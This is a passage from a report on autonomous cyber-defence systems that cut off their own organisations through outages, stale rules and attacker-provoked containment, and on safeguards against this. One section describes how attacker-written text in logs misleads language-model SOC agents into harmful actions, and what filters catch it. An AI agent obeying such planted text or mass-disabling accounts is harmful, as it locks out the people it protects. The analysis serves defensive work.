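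Microsoft's monitoring detected a problem within two minutes, but engineers needed 70 minutes to confirm the congestion. By 13:58 they had rerouted enough traffic to end most of the disruption, which had lasted more than four times as long as the attack.

Some connections kept failing until 19:43. The preliminary review suggests that the customers still affected were those whose software did not retry failed connections. A later timeline, *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), gives a further cause, a device in Europe that was still attracting traffic after the control system had sent it a command to stop. Engineers found the device at 16:15 but couldn't reach it to repeat the command, and they finished removing it from the network at 19:32.

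The outage affected the Azure portal and parts of Microsoft 365. Help Net Security reported that some users could not reach services including the Entra and Intune administration tools, while Teams and email kept working. An administrator might therefore have been unable to re-enable a wrongly disabled account that afternoon.

None of these accounts mentions AI. The detection was correct and the automated response worked, but problems began when the system tried to withdraw it. The same can happen when Defender isolates a machine that then can't receive the command to reconnect. Tests of an autonomous responder should therefore cover lifting containment as well as applying it, ideally while part of the network is unreachable.

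Microsoft added the missing configuration to stop a similar fault from spreading between regions. It also planned to improve its checks for invalid configurations and its monitoring of protection systems that keep carrying traffic after losing contact with the control system. It expected to finish both by November 2024.

### One phishing site and a whole storage service

In the Cloudflare case, a human operator gave the harmful command. Cloudflare runs internet services for other companies, including R2, which stores their files. On 6 February 2025, the operator was handling a routine complaint about a phishing site hosted on R2. The operator meant to act on that site but, at 08:12 UTC, disabled the gateway that handles every request to R2. Cloudflare (2025) reported that all R2 operations failed for 59 minutes, from 08:14 to 09:13.

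Other services that depended on R2 failed too. Customers could not upload or stream video, and three-quarters of the queries to one of Cloudflare's databases failed. R2 lost no stored files, but Cloudflare lost some of the log data it delivers to customers, up to 13.6% in deliveries to R2 and up to 4.5% in deliveries elsewhere. Security teams use logs like these as telemetry, so an outage caused by one defender can leave gaps in the evidence available to others.

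Cloudflare blamed human error, but it put more of the blame on gaps in its own controls. Its teams keep test systems and live systems in separate accounts to limit the damage from a mistake, but the abuse-handling system could not recognise these internal accounts and refuse to act on them. It had a check that stopped operators from accidentally blocking Cloudflare's internal web addresses, but the check did not cover disabling a product.

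Engineers took half an hour to find the cause and another half hour to undo it. At 08:46 they tried to switch the gateway back on, but the administration tool they needed relied on R2. They had no direct way to reverse the original command, so they had to call in a team with deeper access and then redeploy the gateway.

An action is only reversible in practice if the means of reversing it still work afterwards. An autonomous responder could easily disable those means itself. If it isolates the directory server, for example, administrators may be unable to log in to the console they need to release the server.

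A person took this action without AI, which shows that having a person in the loop is not enough. NIST's guide sensibly recommends that incident handlers be able to contain an incident by hand, but a tired or hurried person can also choose the wrong target. A tool that will not disable a company's main service protects against that mistake whether a person or an automated system makes it.

Cloudflare immediately added that refusal and temporarily removed the option to disable products from its abuse-review screen. It also began requiring a second person's approval whenever an investigator wants to go beyond the remedies the system recommends. As with wiping a device, the delay from a second approval does little harm here, because a phishing complaint can usually wait a few more minutes.

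### Emergency rules that stayed in place

A defence can also do harm slowly, after the reason for it has gone. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* (2026) describes rules that staff at the code-sharing site had added during waves of abuse and never removed. As a result, people who made only a few ordinary requests, perhaps by following a link from another site, got a "too many requests" error.

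The rules combined two tests. One checked whether a request matched a "fingerprint", a combination of technical features that had once been typical of abusive traffic. The other applied criteria specific to GitHub. GitHub blocked only requests that met both, which were between 0.5% and 0.9% of those that matched a fingerprint.

In the hour before the clean-up, GitHub wrongly blocked three or four of every 100,000 requests. This small share doesn't show how good the rules were, because GitHub doesn't report how many of the blocked requests were abusive. Suppose that during an attack, a rule blocks 996 abusive requests and four harmless ones out of every 100,000. Its precision, the share of blocked requests that are abusive, is 99.6%. When the attackers move on, the unchanged rule blocks only the four harmless requests, and its precision falls to zero.

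The errors probably also fell repeatedly on the same people. A browser's technical features change little between visits, so someone who matched a fingerprint on Monday may well have matched it again on Tuesday. That person would have found the site unreliable, which an average across all traffic does not show.

GitHub learned of the problem from complaints on social media. Azure and Cloudflare had detected their outages within minutes, but those were large or total failures of a service. At GitHub, only three or four requests in 100,000 failed, which is much harder to see on a chart. A vendor might also fail to notice that its autonomous system was wrongly isolating one laptop a week.

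Finding the responsible rules also took some work because GitHub can block a request at several layers of its infrastructure, each with a different log format. Investigators started from the times users reported, followed the requests through two sets of logs and matched them to the old rules. GitHub then reviewed what each rule was blocking and removed those that no longer served a purpose. It now plans to treat emergency rules as temporary unless someone documents a decision to keep them.

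GitHub does not mention AI. Its staff added the rules, and software applied them automatically. The same problem could affect a system that learns from past attacks, because the patterns it learned may later become common among harmless users too. The problem could be harder to find in a trained model, which has no list of old rules to review.

### Containment that looked like an attack

The system's verdict was correct in the case where AI's role was clearest. In the spring of 2025, a user at an unnamed organisation entered a password on a phishing site. According to CSO Online, Defender detected this and, within minutes, disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several machines.

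The organisation's analysts saw these changes but did not realise that Defender was making them. They suspected that an intruder was moving through the network or had already compromised much of it. They escalated the case as an emergency and involved the organisation's security leadership. They discovered the real cause only after further investigation.

*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a SANS Institute student paper mainly about a laboratory test in which an attacker deliberately provokes containment, reports the incident. CSO Online gives no figures for how many people lost access or how long the emergency lasted, and the organisation has not published its own account. This makes it the least certain of the six cases. It is still plausible, because containing a single user changes many machines almost at once, and an intruder with a stolen account may also leave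 traces on many machines.

This would presumably count as a correct containment in Microsoft's precision figure, because somebody really had given away a password. The harm was the time senior staff then spent on an attack that was not spreading. An analyst who thinks an intruder is disabling accounts could do more damage by re-enabling the one account that should stay disabled, or by shutting down healthy parts of the network to stop the supposed spread. The false alerts about DigiCert led some organisations to rebuild healthy machines, and a correct action can provoke the same kind of overreaction if nobody can tell where it came from.

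Microsoft did not comment on the paper, but told CSO Online that customers can see all the actions Defender takes and reverse them. That may be true in the console, but it helps less if analysts are looking at login failures in another tool, where nothing identifies Defender as the cause. A fairly simple improvement would be to label every change with the name of the system that made it and the reason.

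Attack disruption uses AI, but it is unclear how much of the decision depended on it because there is no public record of which components detected the phishing or chose the response. A playbook without AI could have caused the same confusion by disabling the same account and restricting the same machines, although somebody on the team would have been more likely to know that the playbook existed.

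### The US outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a series of US outages led to a public argument about AI and security patches. Within a week, Microsoft 365 failed, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide, JPMorgan Chase customers couldn't log in to their accounts, and the National Security Agency's (NSA) classified network went down. Bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI were to blame, according to anonymous sources in a newspaper report. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises that report, which its outlet had not verified. There was pressure to patch, since Microsoft's monthly update in October had fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. But the organisations' own initial explanations, listed in *Banks, Flights, Spy Networks*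 (Gatz, 2026), were a software bug at JPMorgan, new routers at the FAA and scheduled maintenance at the NSA. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes its outage to a latent Windows defect, which caused failures when planned maintenance, redirected Teams traffic and peak demand coincided. The defect arrived in a July update, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). If rushed patches did cause some of the other outages, those outages show defensive changes doing harm, but they are not examples of autonomous response, because nobody has reported that a system detected an intrusion and contained it.

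### The missing playbook failures

There appears to be no detailed public account of a SOAR playbook causing an outage at a named organisation, which is surprising given how long organisations have used playbooks to isolate machines and disable accounts. Splunk's *Recovering from an incident using SOAR* does warn customers that badly configured responses can have "dire consequences", and gives the example of a playbook that is supposed to delete malware but deletes the wrong files. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly warns about disrupted services, but neither source describes an actual case.

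Most publicly reported SOAR failures are failures to act. In May 2025, a fault in one version of Splunk's SOAR platform made playbooks appear to load while the logic behind them failed. The problem lasted about four days, although Splunk offered a workaround, according to the notice in IsDown's *Outage in Splunk Cloud* (2025). On 1 April 2026, some Secureworks customers' playbooks may not have run for about 3.6 hours, according to IsDown's *Outage in Secureworks* (2026).

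IsDown's pages class both incidents as minor, and perhaps they were. But a playbook that appears to work and does nothing is a serious problem if an attack happens during those four days, particularly for a small team that relies on it overnight. The notices do not report whether any customer was attacked in that time. AI does not appear in either notice, apart from an automatically generated summary of the Secureworks one.

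The lack of publicly known cases of harm is weak evidence that playbooks are safe, because organisations have several reasons to keep quiet. A playbook usually belongs to one organisation, so when it goes wrong, outsiders may not be able to tell what happened. If a company's own playbook disables 300 accounts, its employees will probably hear only that there is an IT problem, and its customers may hear nothing. By contrast, the Entra lockouts affected many organisations on the same morning, and administrators compared notes on Reddit before Microsoft had explained anything publicly.

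A detailed explanation can also help attackers. GitHub said it had simplified its account to avoid revealing how its defences work, even though it had already removed the rules it was describing. A company that disclosed exactly what caused its playbook to isolate a server would show attackers how to repeat the outage. This is a good reason to withhold the trigger, but not to withhold how many people were affected or how long it took to restore their access.

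Reputation must matter as well. Help Net Security cites security researcher Kevin Beaumont's view that Microsoft tried to keep attention away from an earlier attack on its services, in June 2023. An outage caused by a company's own security team may be even more embarrassing than one caused by an attacker. Such an outage also may not meet NIST's main definition of an incident, so the security team may never record it as one.

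Most public cases come from large technology companies whose failures were too visible to hide, or whose customers expect a written explanation. These cases are good evidence of how defences go wrong, but not of how often they do, or of whether autonomous systems cause more outages than people do, because nobody has counted the outages or the actions that caused no trouble. Even a detailed explanation can change, as Microsoft's explanation of an Azure outage did within two days.

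Vendors could fill part of this gap without naming any customer or describing any trigger. Microsoft can presumably see when an administrator releases a machine or re-enables an account before the containment expires. An early release doesn't always mean that the containment was wrong, since the administrator may have finished the clean-up. But a yearly count of early releases, with the reasons administrators gave and the time people spent cut off, would be more informative about self-inflicted harm than all the published cases.

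## Attackers who provoke the defence into shutting out its owner

The outages described so far were accidental. But an attacker who knows what evidence a defence reacts to can supply that evidence. Attacker-triggered containment is containment that an attacker deliberately provokes to harm the defender. The attacker doesn't have to break into the security software, because the software is doing what its owner set it up to do.

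The problem is hard to remove because the defence has to respond to signs of an attack, and attackers can produce those signs deliberately. More trustworthy records don't solve this. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021), a paper on training automated defenders, points out that cryptography can protect logs from tampering, but it gives more weight to the threat of an intruder who misleads the defender through real activity on machines they control. The defender would then draw the wrong conclusion from accurate logs.

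### Locked accounts and forged addresses

The simplest version of this attack abuses account lockouts and is much older than EDR or SOAR. Many websites and company networks lock an account when somebody seems to be guessing its password. Anyone who can trigger the lock can keep the owner out without learning the password. For example, a bidder in an online auction might lock a rival's account shortly before the auction closes. The usual remedies are locks that expire automatically, or a delay between login attempts instead of a lock.

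Automatically blocking addresses has a similar weakness. Internet traffic carries its sender's address, but the sender can forge it, so the defence may block somebody innocent. Network Computing, a trade magazine, described this risk when automatic blocking products were fairly new. In its example, an attacker forges traffic from every address belonging to AOL, then a large internet provider. A company that blocked all those addresses would shut out every customer who used AOL.

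Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud* advised staff to leave blocking off until they understood exactly what it would block. They should then block a single connection rather than a whole address where possible, and keep any block on an address short, since the address might soon belong to someone else. They should also never block an address because of traffic outside an established connection. Someone who forges an address normally doesn't receive the replies, so a two-way exchange is better evidence of who the sender is.

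Most of this is still good advice for systems that disable accounts or isolate machines. But the last point helps less against an intruder inside the network, because someone who has logged in with a stolen password has a real connection and isn't forging an address.

Forged traffic has also made large American banks look hostile. According to CyberScoop's *Someone is spoofing big bank IP addresses*, addresses belonging to Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and SunTrust appeared to be scanning large parts of the internet. The traffic was too light to overwhelm any systems. Andrew Morris, founder of the internet-monitoring company GreyNoise, suggested the aim might be to trick firewalls and other products into blocking the banks, which would embarrass the vendors. The banks then had to contact each vendor that was blocking them and explain the mistake.

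Nobody has established who did it or why. ThreatSTOP, a security vendor, connected the campaign with a dispute over Spamhaus, a non-profit organisation that tracks abusive addresses. It also said that such attempts to manipulate the industry's automation recur occasionally, but this is one vendor's impression rather than a count. Morris thought the episode might do some good by forcing vendors to remove false positives, since nobody can prevent forgery on this scale.

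### The complaints against Tor

The Tor Project's own account, *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), describes a better-documented campaign against Tor in 2024. Tor is a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through several volunteer-run servers, called relays. An attacker forged traffic so that relays appeared to be scanning other people's computers. Automated systems reacted by sending abuse complaints to the companies that hosted the relays, including OVH and Hetzner. Some of these companies then suspended relays or blocked connections to important Tor servers.

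The complaints began on 20 October, and investigators found and shut down the source on 7 November, with help from Morris and others. A few relays went offline temporarily. The Tor Project reported no effect on users, but operators had to answer complaints, and some were still trying to get their hosting accounts back after the attack had ended. One participant on Tor's mailing list for relay operators warned the others to expect several more days of mistaken complaints while hosting companies worked through the backlog, and to watch for a new variation of the attack.

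The Tor Project is the victim, but its account is credible, partly because it reports little damage. It also partly blames people who made the effects worse by refusing to investigate. The attack targeted relays that pass traffic only within the Tor network, so a complaint that one of them was scanning strangers' computers should have looked odd to anyone who knew what the relay did. A person in the process helps only if they check the evidence, and a hosting company handling thousands of complaints may find it cheaper to suspend the customer.

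Tor was also harder to shut out than most companies would be, because its relays are spread across many hosting companies. Each host decides separately whether to act on a complaint, so the attacker could not get all the relays cut off at once. A company that keeps all its accounts in one directory, with one system that can disable them, is much more exposed.

### Eighteen disabled accounts

Enriquez tested this kind of exposure in the SANS Institute student paper of May 2026. He built a small network with 18 accounts and protected it with Microsoft Defender. He then imitated a human intruder operating in several of the accounts until Defender detected an attack with high confidence. According to CSO Online, Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the account of the domain administrator, who controls the directory. Nobody could then log in through the directory.

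Enriquez calls this attack "Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption". He argues that systems like Defender don't consistently account for how their actions affect the whole organisation. Each of the 18 decisions might have been reasonable on its own, but together they shut everyone out. This is the problem of errors that coincide, except that here an attacker deliberately makes them coincide.

The harm the paper reports came from disabling accounts, which Defender's attack disruption could already do before the new device isolation feature existed. CSO Online presented the paper as a warning about that feature, but a customer who declined it would still have the problem.

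The test shows that this outcome is possible, but gives little evidence of how likely it is. It involved one product in a laboratory, with 18 accounts and no real employees. A company with 10,000 employees would have several administrators, some of whom might notice the first few lockouts and intervene. It would also produce far more ordinary activity, which could make the attack harder or easier to stage.

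The seriousness of the attack also depends on how many of the accounts Enriquez controlled at the start, but CSO Online reports only that he used several. If he had to misuse each account before Defender disabled it, the attack is not very alarming, because an intruder who already controls every account, including the domain administrator's, can do much worse directly. If misusing a few accounts was enough to make Defender disable the rest, Defender gave the intruder a new ability to disable accounts they did not control. Another researcher could settle this by repeating the test with different numbers of compromised accounts and reporting how many uncompromised accounts Defender disabled each time.

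Microsoft's reported 99% precision is weak evidence of how Defender would handle such an attack. The figure covers all containments, and attackers were presumably trying to provoke very few of them. Suppose Microsoft's records contain 10,000 containments, of which 100 were wrong. Adding 18 more wrong ones would lower the precision only from 99% to 98.8%, even though one company had lost every account. The 18 might not even count as wrong, because there was an intruder in the network and a reviewer could reasonably record that Defender had detected and contained a real attack.

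Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that automatic isolation and attack disruption are not new ideas and that they matter most to organisations whose security teams lack resources. But he said they need careful tuning, because attackers could otherwise delay the response to an attack by disrupting administrators' accounts. This is more plausible than the claim about shutting down a whole directory, because the attacker would only need Defender to disable the accounts of the few people who could interfere.

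Microsoft advises customers to leave attack disruption on. It told CSO Online that "opting out materially increases risk", because an attacker can do serious harm in even a few extra minutes. Customers can exclude particular users, devices or addresses if they are worried about them. Microsoft has an interest in this advice, but the speed of recent attacks supports it. In an intrusion at an internet provider, which Microsoft linked to an AI attack tool, the attacker compromised three more servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). Most organisations would probably be less safe with attack disruption switched off, because ransomware attacks are common, while the only evidence that attackers can provoke it into shutting out its owner is a single laboratory test.

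Ullrich does not recommend switching it off either. But the organisations that benefit most from it are also the least likely to tune it. A company with two overworked IT staff may accept the default settings and never decide which accounts Defender should leave alone.

Customers can normally reverse Defender's actions, but in the test Defender locked out the domain administrator too. An administrator with a separate account in Microsoft's cloud might have been able to undo the damage, but CSO Online does not report whether Enriquez tried this or how long recovery took.

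### Evidence the attacker writes

An intruder can influence an ordinary detector only through behaviour, but can also influence a language model through text, because the model reads logs that attackers partly write. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) gives the example of a cloud storage service that records the exact file name in each request, which the requester can choose freely. The provider is right to keep an accurate record, but any language model that reads the log then also reads the attacker's text. The paper therefore treats logs as untrusted input. Decoys, fake resources set up to attract intruders, increase the exposure because an intruder can leave text in them and expect a defender to read it.

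In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026), planted telemetry misled language-model agents into taking harmful actions on the IT systems they run. A filter that removed untrusted text from the telemetry reliably blocked the attack without making the agents worse at their normal work.

Such a filter works well when the attack depends on text that the agent doesn't need. But a SOC agent may need the text that carries the attack, since the wording of a phishing email or the name of a malicious file can be important evidence. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) uses two layers of protection for this kind of agent, one of which is a filter that looks for hidden instructions in log content. The filter raised the share of test attacks detected from 25% to 94.5%, while wrongly flagging one harmless input in 1,000.

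The other layer limits the damage when that happens. Much as in PocketAgents, it has a fixed list of actions and software checks before anything runs. In a live test, the model made two kinds of mistake, choosing an imprecise target and drifting from the intended action, and these checks stopped both.

Neither layer can detect misleading evidence. If an intruder makes a healthy server look compromised without writing any instructions, the filter has nothing to find, and a request to isolate that server could pass the other checks too.

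Policies trained by reinforcement learning don't read text, but attackers can still mislead them through behaviour. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021) describes a trained defender on a network of ten machines. The defender could isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network, and it lost points for doing either to a machine that was behaving normally. It performed significantly worse when the attacker added simple deceptive behaviour. This suggests that penalising needless isolation in training isn't enough if the training never includes a deceptive attacker. However, the experiment is old and small, and it did not show that an attacker could choose which machine the defender would cut off.

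### How likely such an attack is

The different forms of the attack require very different amounts of access, and the public evidence for them varies too.

| Form | What the attacker needs | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Locking somebody's account | The name of the account | Long-known problem |
| Getting an innocent address blocked | The ability to forge traffic | Campaigns against Tor and US banks |
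| Misleading a language-model agent | A way to put text into the logs | Experiments |
| Making a responder disable an organisation's accounts | Access to the network, probably through stolen accounts | One laboratory test |

The attacks that need the least access have so far done limited damage. The most damaging one requires an intruder who is already inside, and such an intruder usually has other options. Burbano's *Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers* analyses an attacker with even more access, who has already compromised part of the defence agent. An attacker with full control of the responder could order it to isolate machines and would not need to provoke it. Provocation is most useful to an attacker who has enough access to look dangerous but not enough to cause the same damage directly.

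Provoking containment also hurts the attacker, because it reveals the intrusion and they probably lose the accounts and machines they used. A ransomware group usually wants to stay hidden until it is ready to encrypt files, and it can't demand much money for an outage that administrators can reverse themselves.

Such groups have a strong reason to switch off the defence instead. *What happens when security tools go dark before the ransomware* (Reinfeld, 2026) describes an attack on a critical infrastructure operator by a group using the Warlock ransomware. The group disabled the security tools on 40 machines in two hours, and only then started encrypting. The attackers had more freedom with the tools disabled, and provoking a response would have restricted them.

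The 2025 attack on a public sector organisation also suggests that intruders usually see containment as an obstacle. Microsoft reports that after Defender blocked an administrator's account, the intruder tried to reset the password of that account and others, and to steal credentials from a backup device. The intruder wanted to get back in, and although this is only one case, most intruders after data or money would presumably want the same.

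The calculation changes if the attacker's goal is disruption. A politically motivated group might be satisfied with closing a hospital's booking system for a day, even if the hospital lost no data. An angry employee might want the same and would already have a working account. The administrators' ability to reverse the containment matters little to either attacker, because a day of disruption is the harm they wanted.

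An attacker might also provoke containment in one place to gain time in another. Attackers have long used floods of alerts to distract defenders from a quieter intrusion, and locking out the administrators, as Ullrich describes, could work better. A ransomware group could find this useful even though it has little interest in the outage itself. It would be risky, because the same alerts might bring in outside help or lead the company to shut down the machines the group was about to encrypt.

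There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker provoking an autonomous response system into shutting out the enterprise that owns it. The Tor and bank campaigns are confirmed, but other organisations' systems and staff did the blocking. Those attacks also took place outside the victims' networks, where anyone could compare what they had seen.

The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that such attacks are rare, because a company would struggle to hide that all its employees had lost access at once. Smaller cases would be much easier to miss. If Defender disables three administrators' accounts during an intrusion, the company can see that they were disabled, but not whether the intruder intended it. Staff may record it as a successful containment or as a false positive. In the spring 2025 incident that Enriquez also describes, analysts mistook Defender's actions for an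 intruder's, and they could just as easily overlook an intruder who was provoking Defender.

On present evidence, an organisation is more likely to be harmed by its responder's ordinary mistakes, or by an attacker who disables the responder, than by an attacker who provokes it. This could change as more organisations leave the same few products on their default settings, since an attacker who learned to provoke one product could try the same method on many victims. The damage would depend heavily on whether anyone could still get in to reverse the containment. A large company with administrators in several separate systems might lose a few hours, while a small one with a single administrator could be locked out of its own network, as in Enriquez's test.

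## Limits on what the system may do alone

In Enriquez's laboratory test, nothing stopped Defender from disabling all 18 accounts, including that of the administrator who could have reversed the damage. Enriquez concludes that autonomous containment needs safeguards for privileged accounts and system-wide limits. Several products already have such limits, but a rule that keeps the software from harming a healthy machine usually also blocks or delays its response to a real intruder.

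### Exclusions and emergency accounts

The simplest limit is a list of things the system must leave alone. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how administrators can exclude user accounts, device groups, and IP addresses or ranges. Exclusions prevent a wrong verdict from cutting off a machine or account that the organisation can't do without. trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*, a post on an independent blog, gives a trading-floor workstation and a tablet in an operating theatre as examples. It recommends that the business, not the SOC alone, decide what goes on the list. Blumira, a security vendor, advises its customers to turn off automatic isolation on domain controllers and other business-critical servers.

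The system won't automatically contain an intruder on an excluded machine, and organisations tend to exclude the assets intruders want. Microsoft describes highly privileged accounts as "arguably the most important assets for attackers". Excluding a group of devices also stops Defender from investigating them automatically, so the organisation may lose evidence as well as containment. Somebody should be on call for alerts about excluded machines.

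Exclusions can also cover less than an administrator expects. According to Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions*, they don't apply to responses triggered by a customer's own detection rules. Freitas and Gharib found that some of those rules are very noisy. An administrator could exclude the finance director's account from attack disruption, and one of the company's own rules could still disable it. For critical servers, the kind of partial containment Microsoft uses on domain controllers is usually better than exclusion because it leaves some protection in place.

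An emergency administrator account, often called a "break-glass" account, is not used for ordinary work and lets somebody log in and reverse a mistake after the usual administrators have lost access, as they did in Enriquez's test. The account has to be out of the responder's reach, which means excluding it from automatic containment and keeping it in a separate directory. The console it opens also has to keep working during the outage, unlike the tool Cloudflare's engineers needed.

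The drawback is that the responder will never act against a very powerful account. An organisation can reduce the risk by keeping the password offline and treating every login as an emergency, which is practical because the account should almost never be used. It should also practise using the account, since the password may have expired.

### Caps on containment

A cap limits how many machines or accounts the system may contain in a given period. In Palo Alto Networks' *Automation settings*, an administrator chooses how many machines the customer's automation rules may isolate within a chosen number of hours, or leaves the setting off and has no limit. An article by Atish Dash for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, recommends a similar "circuit breaker" for accounts. If an AI agent tries to revoke too many accounts within a set number of minutes, the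 identity system halts it and brings in a person.

Caps limit the damage from errors that occur together, even when each decision looks reasonable on its own, and they don't require anyone to predict what will go wrong. But the software can't determine whether it has reached the cap because of a mistake or a large attack.

Suppose a company allows its system to disable five accounts per hour. One day, an alert wrongly marks 500 accounts as compromised. On another day, an intruder is using 20 accounts, and the system identifies them all. In both cases, it immediately disables five accounts, then five more each hour.

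| Time since the alert | False alarm: people locked out, no cap | False alarm: people locked out, with cap | Attack: accounts the intruder still has, no cap | Attack: accounts the intruder still has, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 500 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 hour | 500 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 hours | 500 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 hours | 500 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

If staff correct the false alarm just before the two-hour mark, employees lose about 1,000 hours of access without the cap and about 15 with it. In the real attack, the cap gives the intruder 30 extra account-hours (15 in the first hour, 10 in the second and 5 in the third). The first hour is twice the average breakout time CrowdStrike reports, and the intruder may need only one powerful account.

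The cap's value depends on how often each event happens. Suppose an hour without access costs the company $50, so the cap saves about $49,000 in the false alarm. Suppose also that the intruder's extra time raises the chance of a $1 million ransomware attack by 20 percentage points, an expected loss of $200,000. The cap then saves more than it loses only if false alarms on this scale are more than about four times as common as attacks using 20 accounts. The cap makes no difference to attacks that use five accounts or fewer.

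The procedure for when the system reaches its cap matters as much as the size of the cap. If the system alerts someone who responds in ten minutes and approves locking the other 15 accounts, the intruder gains 2.5 account-hours instead of 30. In the false alarm, the same person could see 495 accounts waiting to be locked and stop the lockout. If nobody is on call, a cap that resets every hour only slows the damage. Over a 60-hour weekend, the system would still lock out 300 of the 500 people.

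A company could forbid the system from disabling the last working administrator account. This would have prevented the complete lockout in Enriquez's test. But if the intruder was using that account, the rule would leave them with administrator access, so it makes most sense together with a separate emergency account and an immediate call to a person.

### Temporary and selective containment

A time limit ends mistaken containment even if nobody notices the mistake. Microsoft Defender's device isolation and user containment both have one. Microsoft gives no such limit for disabling an account in the directory, so a person may have to re-enable the account.

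Choosing how long to isolate a machine is hard. An eight-hour isolation that begins at 7 p.m. on a Friday ends at 3 a.m. on Saturday, when the malicious code may still be on the machine and the office is empty. A 72-hour isolation keeps the intruder out until Monday evening, but it also locks out an employee who did nothing wrong. The software could check the machine again before releasing it, but malicious code that can't reach its operator may do very little, so the check could miss it.

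Other software can accidentally end containment early. Microsoft warns that some organisations regularly run a script to ensure that every current employee has a working account. Such a script could re-enable an account that Defender had just disabled during an attack. Organisations should check for such conflicts before turning on autonomous response, because each tool would be working as intended and neither would report a fault.

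Selective isolation also makes mistakes less disruptive. Elastic, another security vendor, lets customers name IP addresses that an isolated machine can still contact. In Defender, exceptions that administrators wrote for manual isolation also apply to automatic isolation. trackr.live points out that a broad list of exceptions could therefore unintentionally weaken the new automatic action. An analyst who isolates a machine manually can see that an exception is dangerous in that case and close it, but the automatic action follows the list.

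### Trial runs, staged release and expiry dates

In a trial run, the system records what it would have done but takes no action. Microsoft calls this audit mode, and ISACA's article calls it "shadow mode". The article recommends measuring the difference between the AI's suggestions and the analysts' decisions to see how well the AI's judgement fits the organisation's tolerance for risk. A trial can expose bad rules before they cut anyone off, but the system doesn't contain threats automatically during the trial.

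Counting every disagreement with analysts as an error by the AI can greatly overstate its error rate. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working SOC. The assistant and the analysts reached the same verdict on 72 tickets and opposite verdicts on seven. In all seven, the assistant had written "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign, but only one was a clear error by the assistant. In that ticket, a computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a machine's internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses the same service, and the alert linked to a sample of such malware as background, but nothing connected the sample to the computer. In some of the other six, the analysts chose "benign" because the network had already dropped the traffic.

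A trial is also unlikely to catch rare mistakes. If a faulty update causes a mass false alarm once every two years on average, a three-month trial has only about a 12% chance of including one. And because nobody loses access during a trial, it can't show which applications stop working when the system isolates a server.

A staged release starts with a small group of machines and then expands. If a vendor sends a new rule to 1% of a million machines, a fault that appears immediately affects 10,000 machines instead of a million. The other 99% wait longer for protection, which matters if the rule responds to an attack already in progress. Staging also misses faults that appear later, such as when a rule flags the end-of-quarter backup as data theft.

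Customers can roll out the feature in stages. Microsoft's *Verify prerequisites and enable Automatic Attack Disruption for a pilot group*, a training exercise, starts with one Windows device and one or two test users. This is enough to check that the feature works but provides almost no information about false alarms. Participants record response time, the number of automatic containments and the change in a security score. In a real pilot, it would be more useful to record how many containments were wrong and how long people were cut off, because a system that isolated healthy machines quickly and often would look good on the first two measures.

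Expiry dates deal with rules that outlast their purpose, as GitHub's did. They are just as useful for exclusions. A company might exclude a server while moving data to it and then forget, leaving it without automatic containment for years. Microsoft's instructions for excluding an IP address mention a name and a note but no end date. However, a rule with an expiry date may lapse while the threat is still there, so someone has to review it in time, and a busy team may just renew everything.

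### A record of what the system did and why

Of these safeguards, a clear record reduces protection the least, because it doesn't delay or prevent any action. It addresses the confusion of spring 2025, when analysts mistook Defender's containment for an intruder's activity. Defender now marks an incident with a tag and a yellow banner, shows which accounts and machines it has contained, and lists every action in Microsoft's Action center. A preview feature also shows whether each action is still in effect.

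An employee whose laptop has been isolated from the network will call the help desk, which may not have access to the security console. trackr.live therefore recommends preparing help-desk staff for these calls, especially from people with Mac and Linux machines, which show no message about the isolation.

It is harder to record why the system acted than what it did, because the explanation a language model writes may not match what produced the decision. Antipov (2026) proposes a better standard in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, an article for a Russian security news site on the limits of AI investigators. The AI should provide the sequence of events, the original log entries and a list of what it could not establish. If the network log never arrived, for example, the AI can't know whether a suspicious program contacted an outside server,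 so it should not report that there was no sign of an attack.

### Approval before the act or review after it

Requiring a person to approve a containment beforehand gives real intruders more time, but reviewing it only afterwards leaves harmless users cut off for longer.

The case for requiring human approval before containment weakens as the system becomes more precise. Suppose a system proposes 100 containments, 99 of them correct, and a person takes ten minutes to review each one. Requiring approval first would let 99 attacks continue for an extra ten minutes, while reviewing afterwards would lock one harmless user out for ten minutes. If only half the proposals were correct, the choice would be between prolonging 50 attacks and locking out 50 harmless users.

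This argument assumes that a later review can repair the mistake, which is often untrue in a factory or on a server that handles orders. In those settings, requiring approval first may be worth the delay even if the system is rarely wrong. At night, a ten-minute wait for a person may become eight hours, whether that person approves the action beforehand or reviews it afterward.

An organisation can also approve certain actions in advance. Expel, which monitors other companies' networks, lets each customer specify which machines Expel may isolate. When an Expel analyst confirms an attack, the company's platform checks the customer's list, and the analyst can isolate the machine without waiting for the customer. A person still judges whether there is an attack, but the arrangement depends on the list being up to date.

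People add most when they know something the software doesn't. ISACA's article describes a hypothetical system that shuts down an old server to stop an intruder, unaware that the server handles $10 million in transactions an hour and has no backup. A person who works with the payments team would probably know this. Antipov's example is a new service that appears on ten servers at once, which looks much less suspicious to someone who has seen the request to install it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a SOC where analysts had to add details about the device, user or data to 12 tickets by hand.

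### Automation bias

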